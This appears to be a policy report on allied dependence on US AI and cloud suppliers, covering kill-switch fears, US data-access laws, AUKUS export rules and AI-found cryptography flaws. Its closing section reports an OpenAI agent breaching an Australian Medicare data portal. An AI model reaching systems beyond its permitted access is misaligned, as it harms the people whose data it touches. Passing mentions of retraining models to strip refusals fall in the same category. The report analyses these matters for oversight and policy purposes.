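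NATO's other large purchase is an air-gapped cloud from Google. It has no connection to the internet or to Google's public cloud, and it will hold classified data. Google Cloud (2025) announced the contract in November 2025, for a joint NATO-Ukraine centre that analyses the lessons of the war and uses them in training. The hardware is Google's, but it stands in a data centre the customer chooses, according to Oladimeji (2025) in *Google Cloud Secures Sovereign Cloud Contract with NATO*. Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato* notes that Britain's defence ministry had signed a similar deal a few months earlier.

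Google expected to integrate the system "in the coming months", but neither side appears to have announced that it is in service. Google has sold its Gemini models for air-gapped use since 2025, one of the few ways to run a leading closed model without a connection to its developer, but it did not name a model in the NATO announcement.

Google calls the product a sovereign cloud, but there is little agreement across NATO on what that term means, as RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) points out, so buyers should ask what it means here. The disagreement delays purchases and makes national systems harder to connect.

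### Three places to run a model

Much of what a supplier or its government can do to an ally depends on which server the model runs on. The table covers only American suppliers.

| | Hosted in the United States | Hosted in Europe by a US company | Isolated on servers the ally runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data | The provider, and US authorities through it | The same, unless the provider has no usable keys; European authorities too | The ally, and any supplier staff it lets in |
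| Who can stop the service | The provider, or Washington by ordering it to | The same, though local managers might resist | The ally; the supplier can only end support or the licence |
| Who can block updates | The provider or Washington | The provider or Washington | The provider or Washington by not supplying them; the ally by not installing them |
| Who can change the safeguards | The provider, at any time | The provider, at any time | The ally, if it holds usable weights and its licence allows changes; otherwise the supplier, in the next version |

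Moving the servers to Europe changes little. It can shorten delays, satisfy rules on where personal data must stay, and put the staff under European employment and secrecy law. Some US companies now run separate European clouds staffed only by EU residents, which would make a sudden shutdown harder to carry out. But the US parent company still owns the business and writes the software.

Isolation changes the first two rows most. A developer in California cannot read logs that never leave a site in Belgium, or close an account on a machine with no outside connection. But someone has to carry every update in by hand, and without updates the system gradually becomes less useful and less secure.

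Isolation also leaves the US government with strong legal leverage. An update that an American company sends to Belgium on a disk is an export, and the Commerce Department could require a licence for it, whatever a court might decide about hosted use.

The last row depends on what "isolated" means in the contract. An ally can retrain an open-weight model to accept tasks that the original refuses. With a closed model on sealed hardware, the ally can run it for years but can't look inside, so if the model refuses to analyse a piece of malware during an attack, the ally has to ask the supplier for a different version.

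### "There are no kill switches"

Palantir says Maven belongs in the third column. In October 2026 Louis Mosley, who runs its business in the UK and Europe, told Reuters that customers had "full operational control" and that neither Palantir nor the US government could switch the software off. Gray (2026), in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*, explains that Mosley needed to offer that reassurance because Ukraine had reported days earlier that its military satellite terminals, which depend on SpaceX's Starlink, had stopped working on fast-moving vehicles. This hampered the drones that intercept Russian attacks.

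American officials, Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, all gave different explanations. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries.

The comparison with Starlink is unfair to Palantir in one respect, because a satellite service always depends on the operator's satellites, whereas software on a customer's own server can run without its maker. But Mosley's answer covers only stopping the service, not how long Maven would stay useful without updates or what would happen when a licence ran out. Mosley also sells the product, and no independent test of the claim appears to be public.

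In April the head of Germany's military cyber command ruled out buying Maven, calling it "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that customers decide whether Palantir staff take part at all, and that any who do are security-cleared citizens of the country concerned. That is a reasonable safeguard against spying, but it leaves the engineer with conflicting duties if an American employer receives an order that German secrecy law forbids the engineer to carry out.

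### The CLOUD Act

Allies worry about who can read their data mainly because of two American laws. The first, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. US prosecutors demanded the emails in 2013, and Microsoft refused. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question by passing the Act in March 2018.

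The Act covers companies under US jurisdiction that offer communications, storage or computing services to the public. If investigators validly demand data in such a company's "possession, custody, or control", the company must hand over the data wherever the server is. A foreign company with enough business in the United States can fall under the same rule. Prompts and answers in the logs of a hosted model would very probably count as such data.

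To obtain the content of messages or files, investigators normally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A provider can contest a demand that would force it to break another country's law. Its position is clearest if that country has an agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain and Australia do. Most NATO members have no such agreement, so their providers would have to rely on a judge's general willingness to respect foreign law.

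The CLOUD Act matters more to an allied bank or contractor that becomes part of a criminal investigation than to a defence ministry, because a prosecutor will seldom want a ministry's plans.

### Section 702

Intelligence agencies are much more likely to want an ally's plans, and they have a separate power. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets the US government compel American service providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. The government doesn't have to suspect anyone of a crime, but its purpose must be to gather foreign intelligence, which includes information about a foreign government that bears on US defence or foreign policy.

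A special court approves the programme's general rules each year, but not individual targets. The government then sends a provider a secret directive to supply the data and whatever help the collection requires. The provider can challenge the directive in that court but may not warn the customer. In 2024 Congress extended the programme to many companies that merely have access to equipment carrying or storing communications.

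Allies are only partly protected from US surveillance. A 2010 authorisation, leaked by Edward Snowden and published by the Washington Post, allowed the National Security Agency to collect information concerning 193 countries, including Germany and France. Only the other four members of the Five Eyes were exempt. The document is old, and the agency may have done far less than it was allowed to do, but a French defence official has little reason to assume that the rules have since become stricter.

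### What encryption and isolation change

Encryption helps against both laws only if the provider does not hold the keys. Most cloud services encrypt stored files by default and keep the keys, so they can decrypt the files for an investigator. If the ally alone holds the keys, the provider can hand over only encrypted data. The CLOUD Act does not require a company to be able to decrypt its customers' files.

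AI makes this protection weaker. A storage company never needs to read a file, but a model has to process the text of a prompt to answer it, so the text is briefly readable on the provider's machines. An ally that stores its logs under its own keys, as Anthropic's newer arrangement allows, protects its past conversations, but new ones would still be exposed if the provider were ordered to copy live traffic. Chips that keep data encrypted in memory during processing can reduce this exposure, though the ally then has to trust the chip and the software around it.

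Isolation works better because it takes the data out of the company's control. An American supplier with no connection to a server, no copy of the files and no staff in the building has nothing to hand over. US intelligence, like Russia's, could still try to break in, but it could not take the easier route of getting the data through the supplier. The remaining risks are that an update contains a hidden function or that an engineer copies data onto a USB stick.

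### Microsoft's answer under oath

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, head of legal and public affairs at Microsoft France, appeared before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never give the US government French citizens' data entrusted to it by public bodies without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not guarantee this, and added that such a transfer had never happened.

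Carniaux also said that Microsoft examines each demand and contests those it considers unfounded, but must comply with valid ones. Microsoft had by then finished a project to keep European customers' data in Europe, so the answer applied to data held in the kind of local data centre that governments ask for.

The testimony is strong evidence of Microsoft's legal position, since Carniaux was under oath and the admission was bad for business. It is weaker evidence that no such transfer has taken place, because Carniaux could speak for what Microsoft France knew, and Microsoft would not necessarily tell a French executive about a secret intelligence directive.

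Microsoft has separately pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud services, RUSI notes. The pledge is useful, but a lawsuit can take months and the company might have to obey in the meantime. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off its services to the court. Both statements can be true, since the prosecutor could lose his mailbox while the court kept its services, but working in the Netherlands did not protect his access.

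A data centre's location only partly determines which laws apply to it. A server in Frankfurt is under German and EU law because of where it is, and also under US law if an American company controls it. EU data-protection law restricts transfers to foreign authorities outside an international agreement, so a company may break one law by obeying the other.

Choosing a European company doesn't always prevent foreign law from applying. In 2025 a court in Ontario upheld an order requiring OVHcloud, a French cloud company with a Canadian subsidiary, to provide Canadian police with data stored in France, Britain and Australia. A ministry that wants only one country's law to apply has to check where its supplier does business as well as where the servers are.

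### France announces a replacement for Palantir

The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced on 16 June 2026 that France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would replace Palantir's tools with those of ChapsVision, a French company. He presented the US order against Anthropic's models, issued four days earlier, as the reason. France could not depend on "the goodwill of certain partners", according to Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction*.

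The DGSI had not yet left Palantir. It had renewed the company's contract for three years in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*. When Palantir insisted that the contract was still in force, Lecornu's office clarified that the agency would keep using the American tools until it could integrate the French ones, "to avoid a capability gap". Landauro reports in *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says* that the integration is likely to take several years.

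Palantir also objected to the comparison with Anthropic. It said the DGSI's system ran on a closed network under French control, so nobody could shut it off remotely, according to a summary of Le Monde's reporting by goargulaainews (2026). If that is accurate, an order like the one in June could not have removed Palantir's software overnight.

In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a French member of parliament had raised a more realistic danger, that Palantir could stop maintaining the tool and leave the DGSI disarmed within months. The member also claimed that there was no guarantee against data being copied during maintenance, and that the DGSI therefore refused to install Palantir on its counter-espionage and economic-security computers. These are a politician's claims, but keeping one supplier away from the most sensitive machines would be an easy precaution for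 any agency.

### Germany chooses the same French software

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, chose ChapsVision's ArgonOS over Palantir, according to reports by three German news organisations. DW noted that neither ChapsVision nor the BfV had confirmed this at the time. The BfV wanted to signal opposition to dependence on American suppliers, according to heise's *Digital Sovereignty*.

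The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the BfV changed vendors, but the German reports describe a purchase of new software and do not mention an existing Palantir system. If the agency never depended on Palantir, its decision was much easier than France's, because it had no data to move and no staff to retrain.

Buying European does not answer every objection to such software. In a paper published by the Bundestag (2026), members who questioned the government about the purchase argued that ArgonOS raised the same basic problems as Palantir. They asked which databases it would search, how it would link people's records and how much it would decide automatically. A French supplier protects German citizens from an American order, but not from a German agency that collects too much data about them.

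### Terms of use can divide allies too

A supplier can restrict a military user through its contract without any government's involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a firm's products out of defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. RUSI reports that by June Trump was saying the company was no longer a threat to national security, but doubts that the dispute is over.

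The first of Anthropic's two limits is less reassuring for allies than it sounds, because it protects only people in America. The company said it supported the use of its models for lawful foreign intelligence, and a German citizen in Berlin counts as a foreigner for that purpose. German officials might reasonably want a supplier to extend the limit to German citizens, but no American agency is likely to agree.

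The second limit could cause trouble inside a joint operation. If an American developer lets the Pentagon remove a safeguard but keeps it for everybody else, an American officer and a Danish officer at the same headquarters could give the same model the same task, and only the American would get an answer. The restriction could also come from Denmark, if its own rules on weapons forbid something that the American version will do.

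The label can affect allied companies. A British manufacturer that sells to the Pentagon may have to keep Claude out of that work, even though the British government uses Anthropic's models and has no complaint about them.

Even a local copy comes with licence terms. Meta's standard conditions for its Llama models forbid military use. In November 2024 it made an exception for the US government and its contractors, and then for the other Five Eyes countries. In September 2025 it extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and EU institutions. This left out most NATO members' own forces. Meta cannot switch off a copy that a ministry has downloaded, but a ministry that ignores the licence, which Californian law governs, takes on a legal risk.

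### Capability against control

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of modernising NATO's forces, told Politico that Europe had no viable alternative to Palantir's Maven system, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. France is the country most eager to build an alternative, which makes his judgement more credible. NATO's top commander, an American general, has also found nothing else that combines such varied data so flexibly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. Ukraine has used Maven widely, and the US military used it in its war with Iran. *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, called European officials reckless for turning away from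 American technology, though Karp is not a neutral judge.

Replacing everything would also be very expensive. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) estimates that a fully sovereign European infrastructure would take years, perhaps decades, to build. Until then, European forces would have to fight with the systems they already had.

European governments are trying something more modest.

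| Country | Plan | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| France | Arcadia, a military AI platform from several suppliers | Ready for use in the field by mid-2027 |
| Germany | A data platform from a shortlist without Palantir | Deployment from 2027 |
| Netherlands | A European replacement for the Palantir software it uses | Within two years |

The German firm Helsing joined the competition in November with Clarity, which can run hundreds of AI agents on a customer's own servers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*.

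A person familiar with Germany's shortlist told Reuters that the candidates could not match Palantir but should achieve about 80% of what is needed within a year. Whether that is enough depends partly on how often Palantir's Maven would be unavailable. If only average performance mattered, the weaker system would be better only if Maven were unavailable more than a fifth of the time, which seems very unlikely.

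The average loss from a cut-off understates the risk, because a cut-off is most likely during a crisis in which Washington and its allies disagree. In November Ukraine reported further Starlink disruptions along the entire front. An army that loses its picture of the battlefield for one week may lose the war in that week, even if the loss is very small when averaged over time. This is the best argument for local control, and it applies most strongly to the few functions a country cannot do without. Less essential functions, such as a planning tool for exercises, can stay under American control.

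NATO can get most of the benefit of interoperability by requiring one agreed data format, whoever supplies the software. Interoperability is often given as a reason for everyone to buy Maven, and the Dutch procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, admits that European expertise is "very fragmented". If each of NATO's 32 members built its own system, connecting every pair separately would take 496 links, but with a shared format it would take only 32, one for each system. Maven already accepts outside products, and companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain have connected theirs.

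The isolated design is unavailable for Mythos because Anthropic offers it only as a hosted service. A ministry could use Mythos for software that many countries share, and keep a weaker local model for the code of its own weapons and classified networks.

NATO could test Mosley's assurance during an exercise by cutting all of Maven's outside connections, sending Palantir's staff home and seeing how long NATO's own staff can keep the system running.

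## The AUKUS export exemption: licence-free sharing among three allies

Since September 2024, American companies have been able to send most military technology to approved users in Britain and Australia without an export licence. The exemption is part of AUKUS, the three countries' defence partnership.

AUKUS dates from 2021 and has two parts. Pillar I is to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II is joint work on advanced technology such as AI, cyber tools and undersea drones. The Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN)* (2026) records that British and Australian ministers, meeting in London on 10 June 2026, welcomed Pillar II's first "signature project", which will develop payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles and should deliver the first in 2027. An Australian patrol aircraft had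 also used AUKUS-designed AI for the first time, to speed up analysis of data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines.

Two days after the meeting, the US Commerce Department cut both countries off from Anthropic's newest models. The AUKUS exemption did not apply, because it covers only the State Department's arms-export rules.

### What the allies had to change

The US arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), cover everything on the US Munitions List, including technical data such as blueprints. They also cover "defense services", such as helping a foreign force use a listed weapon. An exporter normally needs State Department approval, even when the customer is a close ally.

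In December 2023 Congress ordered the department to exempt Australia and Britain once it had certified that their export controls were comparable to America's and that they offered a similar exemption in return. Neither had passed by the following April, according to Harris (2024), in *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*

Australia made the larger legal change. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 created new offences, including one for giving controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit. British and American recipients are exempt. The offence resembles the American rule on deemed exports. Britain had already tightened its law on protected information in the National Security Act 2023. It then issued an open general licence, a standing permission that approved companies can use without applying for each shipment. Crowell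 & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption* concludes that the two countries' changes together met the American conditions.

The State Department expected its rule to cost very little. Most of the burden fell on British and Australian companies and on Australian universities and laboratories with foreign researchers. The companies had to enrol, train staff and meet the security terms. Some of the researchers now needed a permit for conversations that had not required one before, and a university that never buys American weapons gets little benefit in return.

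### The test, step by step

The current test is in the final rule, which the State Department published in the Federal Register (2025) on 30 December 2025. An exporter has to answer six main questions.

To qualify for the exemption, an item must go to, or move within, the physical territory of one of the three countries. Companies complained in 2024 that this left out contractors who support forces overseas. The final rule added a separate exemption for contractors who are embedded with the forces or working alongside them, but it covers only items that originally left the United States under a licence or other approval.

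An American company qualifies for the exemption if it is registered with the State Department and not barred from exporting. National government departments in all three countries qualify automatically. Any other British or Australian body must be listed as an "Authorized User", which requires signing compliance terms and passing a review by its own government in coordination with the State Department. If even one subcontractor is unlisted, the whole transaction fails to qualify. When somebody asked for public notice of removals from the list, the State Department replied that exporters were responsible for checking it.

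**Is the technology excluded?** The Excluded Technology List covers much missile technology, some anti-tamper features, and many classified intelligence and cryptographic systems. An early draft also excluded some source code, but the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), the interim rule, dropped that entry. A transfer must also fall below the value at which the department has to notify Congress, and cannot involve making significant military equipment abroad.

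Classified items can move under the exemption unless they are on the list of excluded items, but each country's usual security rules still apply. A related exemption covers British and Australian staff who also hold another nationality. They need a Secret-level clearance from one of the three governments. According to JD Supra, they must also be in one of the three countries or serve in its armed forces.

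Guidance on the website of BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, describes the exemption as self-certifying. The exporter decides whether a transfer qualifies, without advance approval, and keeps records that officials can inspect later.

A British company that receives an item under the exemption needs American authorisation to send it on to Japan. The same applies to anything the company makes from technical data received under the exemption. Companies asked for a standing permission to pass unclassified items to NATO and Five Eyes countries. The department said in 2024 that it might consider something similar, then refused in 2025 because Congress had meant the exemption to help trade among the three partners.

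### Seven hundred users and a disputed list

More than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorized Users by the end of 2025. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for the two countries against the excluded list and found that the list would have ruled out about 18% of them. According to the Federal Register, the department decided those requests in 16.6 days on average, within the legal targets of 30 days for work under government-to-government agreements and 45 days for most other exports.

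The other 82% of trade may not all move freely now. Some of the remaining requests may have failed another part of the test, for instance because the buyer was not on the list of users. The sample also leaves out transfers already using the exemption, since they need no licence request. The final rule does not give the number or value of those transfers, so the exemption's main benefit is still unmeasured, although the department expected far fewer applications.

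The excluded list drew complaints early. A month after the exemption took effect, *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK* (Robertson, 2024) reported that two senior House Republicans thought the remaining restrictions could hinder competition with China. Companies wanted the exemption to cover more missile technology, and the State Department said it was looking for other ways to help with that (Export Compliance Daily, *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade*, 2024). According to DLA Piper (2026), the final rule did not widen the range of eligible items.

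The list excludes some know-how for designing and building crewed submarines, and one commenter objected that this would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS. The department kept the entry, saying these technologies still needed case-by-case review or a different exemption, which covers work for the US government. The precaution is defensible, since this is some of America's most closely guarded technology, but it means the exemption helps least with the submarine project AUKUS is best known for.

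*AUKUS*, the British government's guidance, explains that each country also has its own list of items excluded from the exemption. The lists differ, so a company in a three-way project has to check all of them. Two commenters called the American list burdensome but didn't name any item to remove, which gave the department little to act on. Others called enrolment slow and inconsistent.

### Two AI examples

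In the first case, a British ministry wants hosted access to a commercial cyber model, and in the second it wants a copy of the weights for a classified network. The answers would be the same for an Australian ministry. The table adds a harder case, in which a US agency has retrained the model on its own secrets.

| | Hosted commercial model | Ordinary commercial weights | Weights retrained on classified US intelligence |
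|---|---|---|---|
| Do arms-export rules apply? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Do commercial export rules apply? | Traditionally not, though the June order assumed so | Yes | Not if the arms rules do |
| Does the AUKUS exemption help? | No, because there is no arms licence to waive | No, for the same reason | Probably not, because the list is likely to exclude the model |
| What permission is needed? | Probably none, unless Commerce demands a licence | Probably none, unless Commerce demands a licence | A State Department licence |

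#### Hosted access

A general-purpose model that banks and hospitals also use is unlikely to count as a military item. The commercial export rules could still apply, but they have traditionally not covered remote use. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the November rule on AI chips narrows that exclusion but does not end it.

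The arms rules could still apply to the people who help the ministry. If the developer's engineers showed a British cyber unit how to use the model with a listed military system, they might be providing a defense service. What counts as a defense service is unclear, and Holland & Knight (2025) reported that the State Department planned to redefine the term and list certain military and intelligence services by name. The department had been trying to do so since at least 2011.

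If the engineers' work counted, the exemption could cover it, because the ministry qualifies automatically and the developer could register. But the excluded list might rule that out. A commenter described an American company that advises Australia's defence department on a classified intelligence system, using only information the Australians supply. The State Department answered that the company would need a licence if the service itself was classified, even though it transferred no American hardware or data. It added that handling classified information does not by itself make a service classified.

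#### A copy of the weights

Sending an ordinary commercial model's weights to Britain is an export under Commerce's rules, and installing the model on a classified network does not make it a weapon. Commerce no longer lists model weights, and it has eased its other controls for the two allies, alongside the State Department's changes, according to Mondaq's *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade with Australia*. A developer could therefore probably send the weights without a licence, unless Commerce wrote another letter like the one in June.

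However, if an American agency has retrained the model for intelligence work on classified material, the weights may be a classified military item that the list excludes, in which case the ministry would have to wait for a licence.

The hardest cases lie in between, such as when a developer removes a commercial model's safeguards and adapts it for a military unit's attacks on enemy networks, without using any classified data. The new version's status as a military item depends largely on whether it was "specially designed" for military use, a test that officials wrote with parts and equipment in mind. The developer could ask the State Department for a ruling before shipping the model.

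The final rule also does not settle what happens if, after delivery, Britain trains its copy on American missile data received under the exemption. The State Department might argue that the new weights were made from that data and could not go to a third country without permission.

### What an AI exemption could borrow

The published test is the feature most worth copying. A British company can work out for itself whether a transfer qualifies before it signs a contract. Nobody outside the US government could have predicted in the same way who would be allowed to use Mythos 5 in June.

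Vetting by the ally's own government would also work for AI. In SK Telecom's case, it would have given the South Korean government a formal role before the White House objected. But the list of approved users would need different members, because AUKUS enrolment suits defence suppliers, while the users of a cyber model include water companies, hospitals and the small firms that maintain their software. Requiring all of them to complete paperwork designed for defence contractors would exclude many of those that most need help.

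A deadline for difficult cases would be useful too. An average wait of 16.6 days is tolerable when an ally wants a model for routine scanning, and much better than the open-ended wait Britain's AI Security Institute faced in September. But it is far too long during an attack, so an AI scheme would need to approve its emergency users in advance.

The exemption also has firmer legal support than access that depends on White House approval, because Congress ordered the State Department to create it. The department can change the details quickly, but it would struggle to abolish the exemption with a private letter. This protection took time to get, and the first licence-free transfer came three years after AUKUS was announced.

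The exemption's territorial rule also suits physical equipment better than software. It works for a radar that stays in Scotland, but it is awkward for a hosted model, which an analyst might use in London one day and Singapore the next. A rule for AI could instead be based on the user, the device and the organisation responsible for both.

The State Department has promised to review the excluded list every year until 2029. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026, so a list that named models would be out of date long before its first review. A list based on measured abilities would last longer, but someone would have to test each new model before allies could have it.

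Rules on onward transfer need the most rethinking. Controls on where an ally sends model weights or passwords are reasonable. But if the rule on products made from American data applied to a model's findings, a British bank might need permission to send a Japanese supplier a fix for a flaw in the supplier's own software. Allied organisations should be able to share patches without permission, and the technical details of an exploit after some delay.

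Record keeping could be stronger for AI than for arms. A company's export files help an investigator months after a part has gone missing, whereas the provider of a hosted model can act on its logs the same day. If an ally ran a downloaded copy, it would have to keep the logs itself and let someone inspect them.

Even a perfect exemption would only remove the government's licence requirement. The developer could still refuse to sell, so an ally would need a contract that promises access and later versions.

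The United States may soon extend the arms exemption's approach to more countries. Brunnstrom (2026), in *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*, reported on 3 December that the State Department wanted to create a general licence "in the next month or so" for some of its most trusted partners, including South Korea. Fleet White, the official in charge, compared it to an early stage of the arrangement for Britain and Australia. The licence would pre-approve some lower-risk military items, and a model able to write working exploits would hardly count as lower-risk.

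## Sharing warnings without the model: encryption weaknesses and the Medicare breach

An ally with neither a licence nor an account may still be told what American models have found. By early December 2026, Britain had been told of weaknesses that AI companies had discovered in widely used cryptography. Australia's government, however, did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of the country's Medicare data portals in June.

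### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key. It also lets a phone check that an update comes from the phone's maker. The common methods rely on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, for example, is safe only as long as nobody can quickly find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different calculation of this kind. A large quantum computer could reverse both, so NIST, the US standards agency, has published replacements, known as post-quantum standards, that use different mathematics.

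On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had found its own set of flaws in some widely used internet cryptography. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, and NIST's new standards do not have them. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

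Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had made the discoveries public on 2 December without naming the companies. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the new standards immediately. These messages are compatible, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) treated them as conflicting, because replacing cryptography takes years and an adversary can record encrypted traffic today to read later.

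On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the new standards. It had shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government first. Nobody outside the small group who knew the details could tell whether the NSA was warning about the same research.

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's research, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He said questions about who had made the discovery,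 and why the details were secret, were "for NSA".

### Advice that leaves out the reason

The NSA gave defenders a seven-page list of steps. According to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026), administrators should list every algorithm their systems use and flag all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521. They should also move servers to TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections, and replace certificates that rely on outdated algorithms. Matishak and Martin add that 3,072-bit RSA may serve as a stopgap where a system cannot yet use the new standards.

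The NSA did not say that anyone had broken the methods it wants removed, and none of them had been approved for US national security systems in the first place, so the list may not reflect what the companies found. German identity cards, for example, use the Brainpool family of curves. The NSA's instruction would cover these curves whether or not they are weak, so a German official cannot tell from it how urgently the cards need replacing.

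Other evidence was mixed. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a version of RSA common in online finance. Prince may just have been cautious, but an ally without a briefing had to choose between his post and the newspaper report.

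### Which allies did Washington brief?

Britain appears to be the only ally whose officials have publicly confirmed a briefing. They had received it by 3 December, but the exact date is not public. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

The Australian Signals Directorate urged organisations to have a refined plan for the change by the end of 2026. In its statement, as quoted in Information Age's *'Do not ignore this'* (2026), it cited the growing risk from quantum computing and frontier AI but did not mention a briefing. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was more tentative, writing only that recent research "could affect" some types of cryptography. Its article, *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026), was published on 5 December,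 two days after Whitehouse called the discovery valid.

Canada may have known less than Britain, or it may have chosen milder wording for a public notice. The lack of any public mention of a briefing is weak evidence that none took place, since both countries belong to the Five Eyes and agencies seldom disclose what they learn through classified channels. Outside the Five Eyes, Germany's cybersecurity agency recommended a quick and consistent switch to quantum-safe cryptography, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026).

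Cloudflare, a private American company, knew about the findings by 2 December. This makes practical sense because Cloudflare can change the encryption on many websites at once, though it may annoy any allied ministry that has not yet been told. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Users with up-to-date devices and reputable services will get the rest of the improvement automatically.

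People who run old or specialised systems have the hardest job. In Canada, *Fears over AI’s threat to encryption spark a race* (Balakrishnan, McIntyre and Reevely, 2026) called the warnings "both alarming and vague". Karl Holmqvist, who runs the Canadian security company Lastwall, compared the task to fixing the Y2K bug without knowing when New Year would arrive.

A rule of thumb usually credited to the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why the date matters. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must last, *y* the years needed to replace the old encryption, and *z* the years until an adversary can break it. The secret is in danger if

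x + y > z

If a ministry has files that must stay secret for 10 years and needs 4 years to replace its encryption, the old encryption must hold for 14 years. The ministry learned from the December warning that *z* was probably smaller than it had thought, but not by how much. It can still sensibly move its longest-lived secrets to the new encryption first, but it cannot tell whether finishing in 2030 would be soon enough.

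| Organisation | Did it know the findings? | Timetable for the new standards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | They made them | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| US federal agencies | The NSA and at least two others did | Most important systems by 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures; everything by 2035 |
| Britain | The NCSC did, at least in outline | Highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 |
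| Canada | No public confirmation | High-priority systems by 2031; the rest by 2035 |
| Australia | No public confirmation | A refined plan by the end of 2026 |

The two companies know the details, and both brought forward deadlines that had been several years away. This looks alarming for everyone else, although the NCSC kept its timetable after its briefing. Young software companies can also move much faster than a government whose equipment may not accept new encryption at all. Allies should still ask Washington whether the companies moved because of what they found or because they could do so easily.

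### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June, an AI agent (a model carrying out a task with some independence) breached the data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules for AI.

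The breach happened in June and the government learned of it in September, so at least 63 days passed. Under Australian privacy law, an organisation that suspects a breach of personal information it holds must take all reasonable steps to assess the suspicion within 30 days. If serious harm to somebody is likely, it must then tell the privacy regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. Critical infrastructure operators must report a cyber incident within either 12 or 72 hours, depending on its effects.

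These deadlines start when the victim becomes aware of a problem. An agency that does not know about an intruder has nothing to assess, and the privacy scheme does not separately require the intruder to tell it. The scheme also covers only personal information, so it would not apply if the intruder reached only statistics that identify nobody. The law works reasonably well when a hospital finds a thief in its own network, but badly when the best evidence of the break-in is in an American developer's logs.

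Such delays can occur because a developer fails to notice what its agent has done, in which case it needs better monitoring. They can also occur because the developer notices but takes too long to tell the victim, which a reporting deadline would help prevent. The developer might reasonably need several days to work out which system the agent entered and what it copied, but it can send a short warning first and the details later.

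A timely warning would have let Australian officials preserve the portal's records, close the entry point and check whether anyone else had used it. Some of that work becomes harder every week because many organisations delete old logs. Officials also need the developer's records, since an agent's requests may look like those of an ordinary user.

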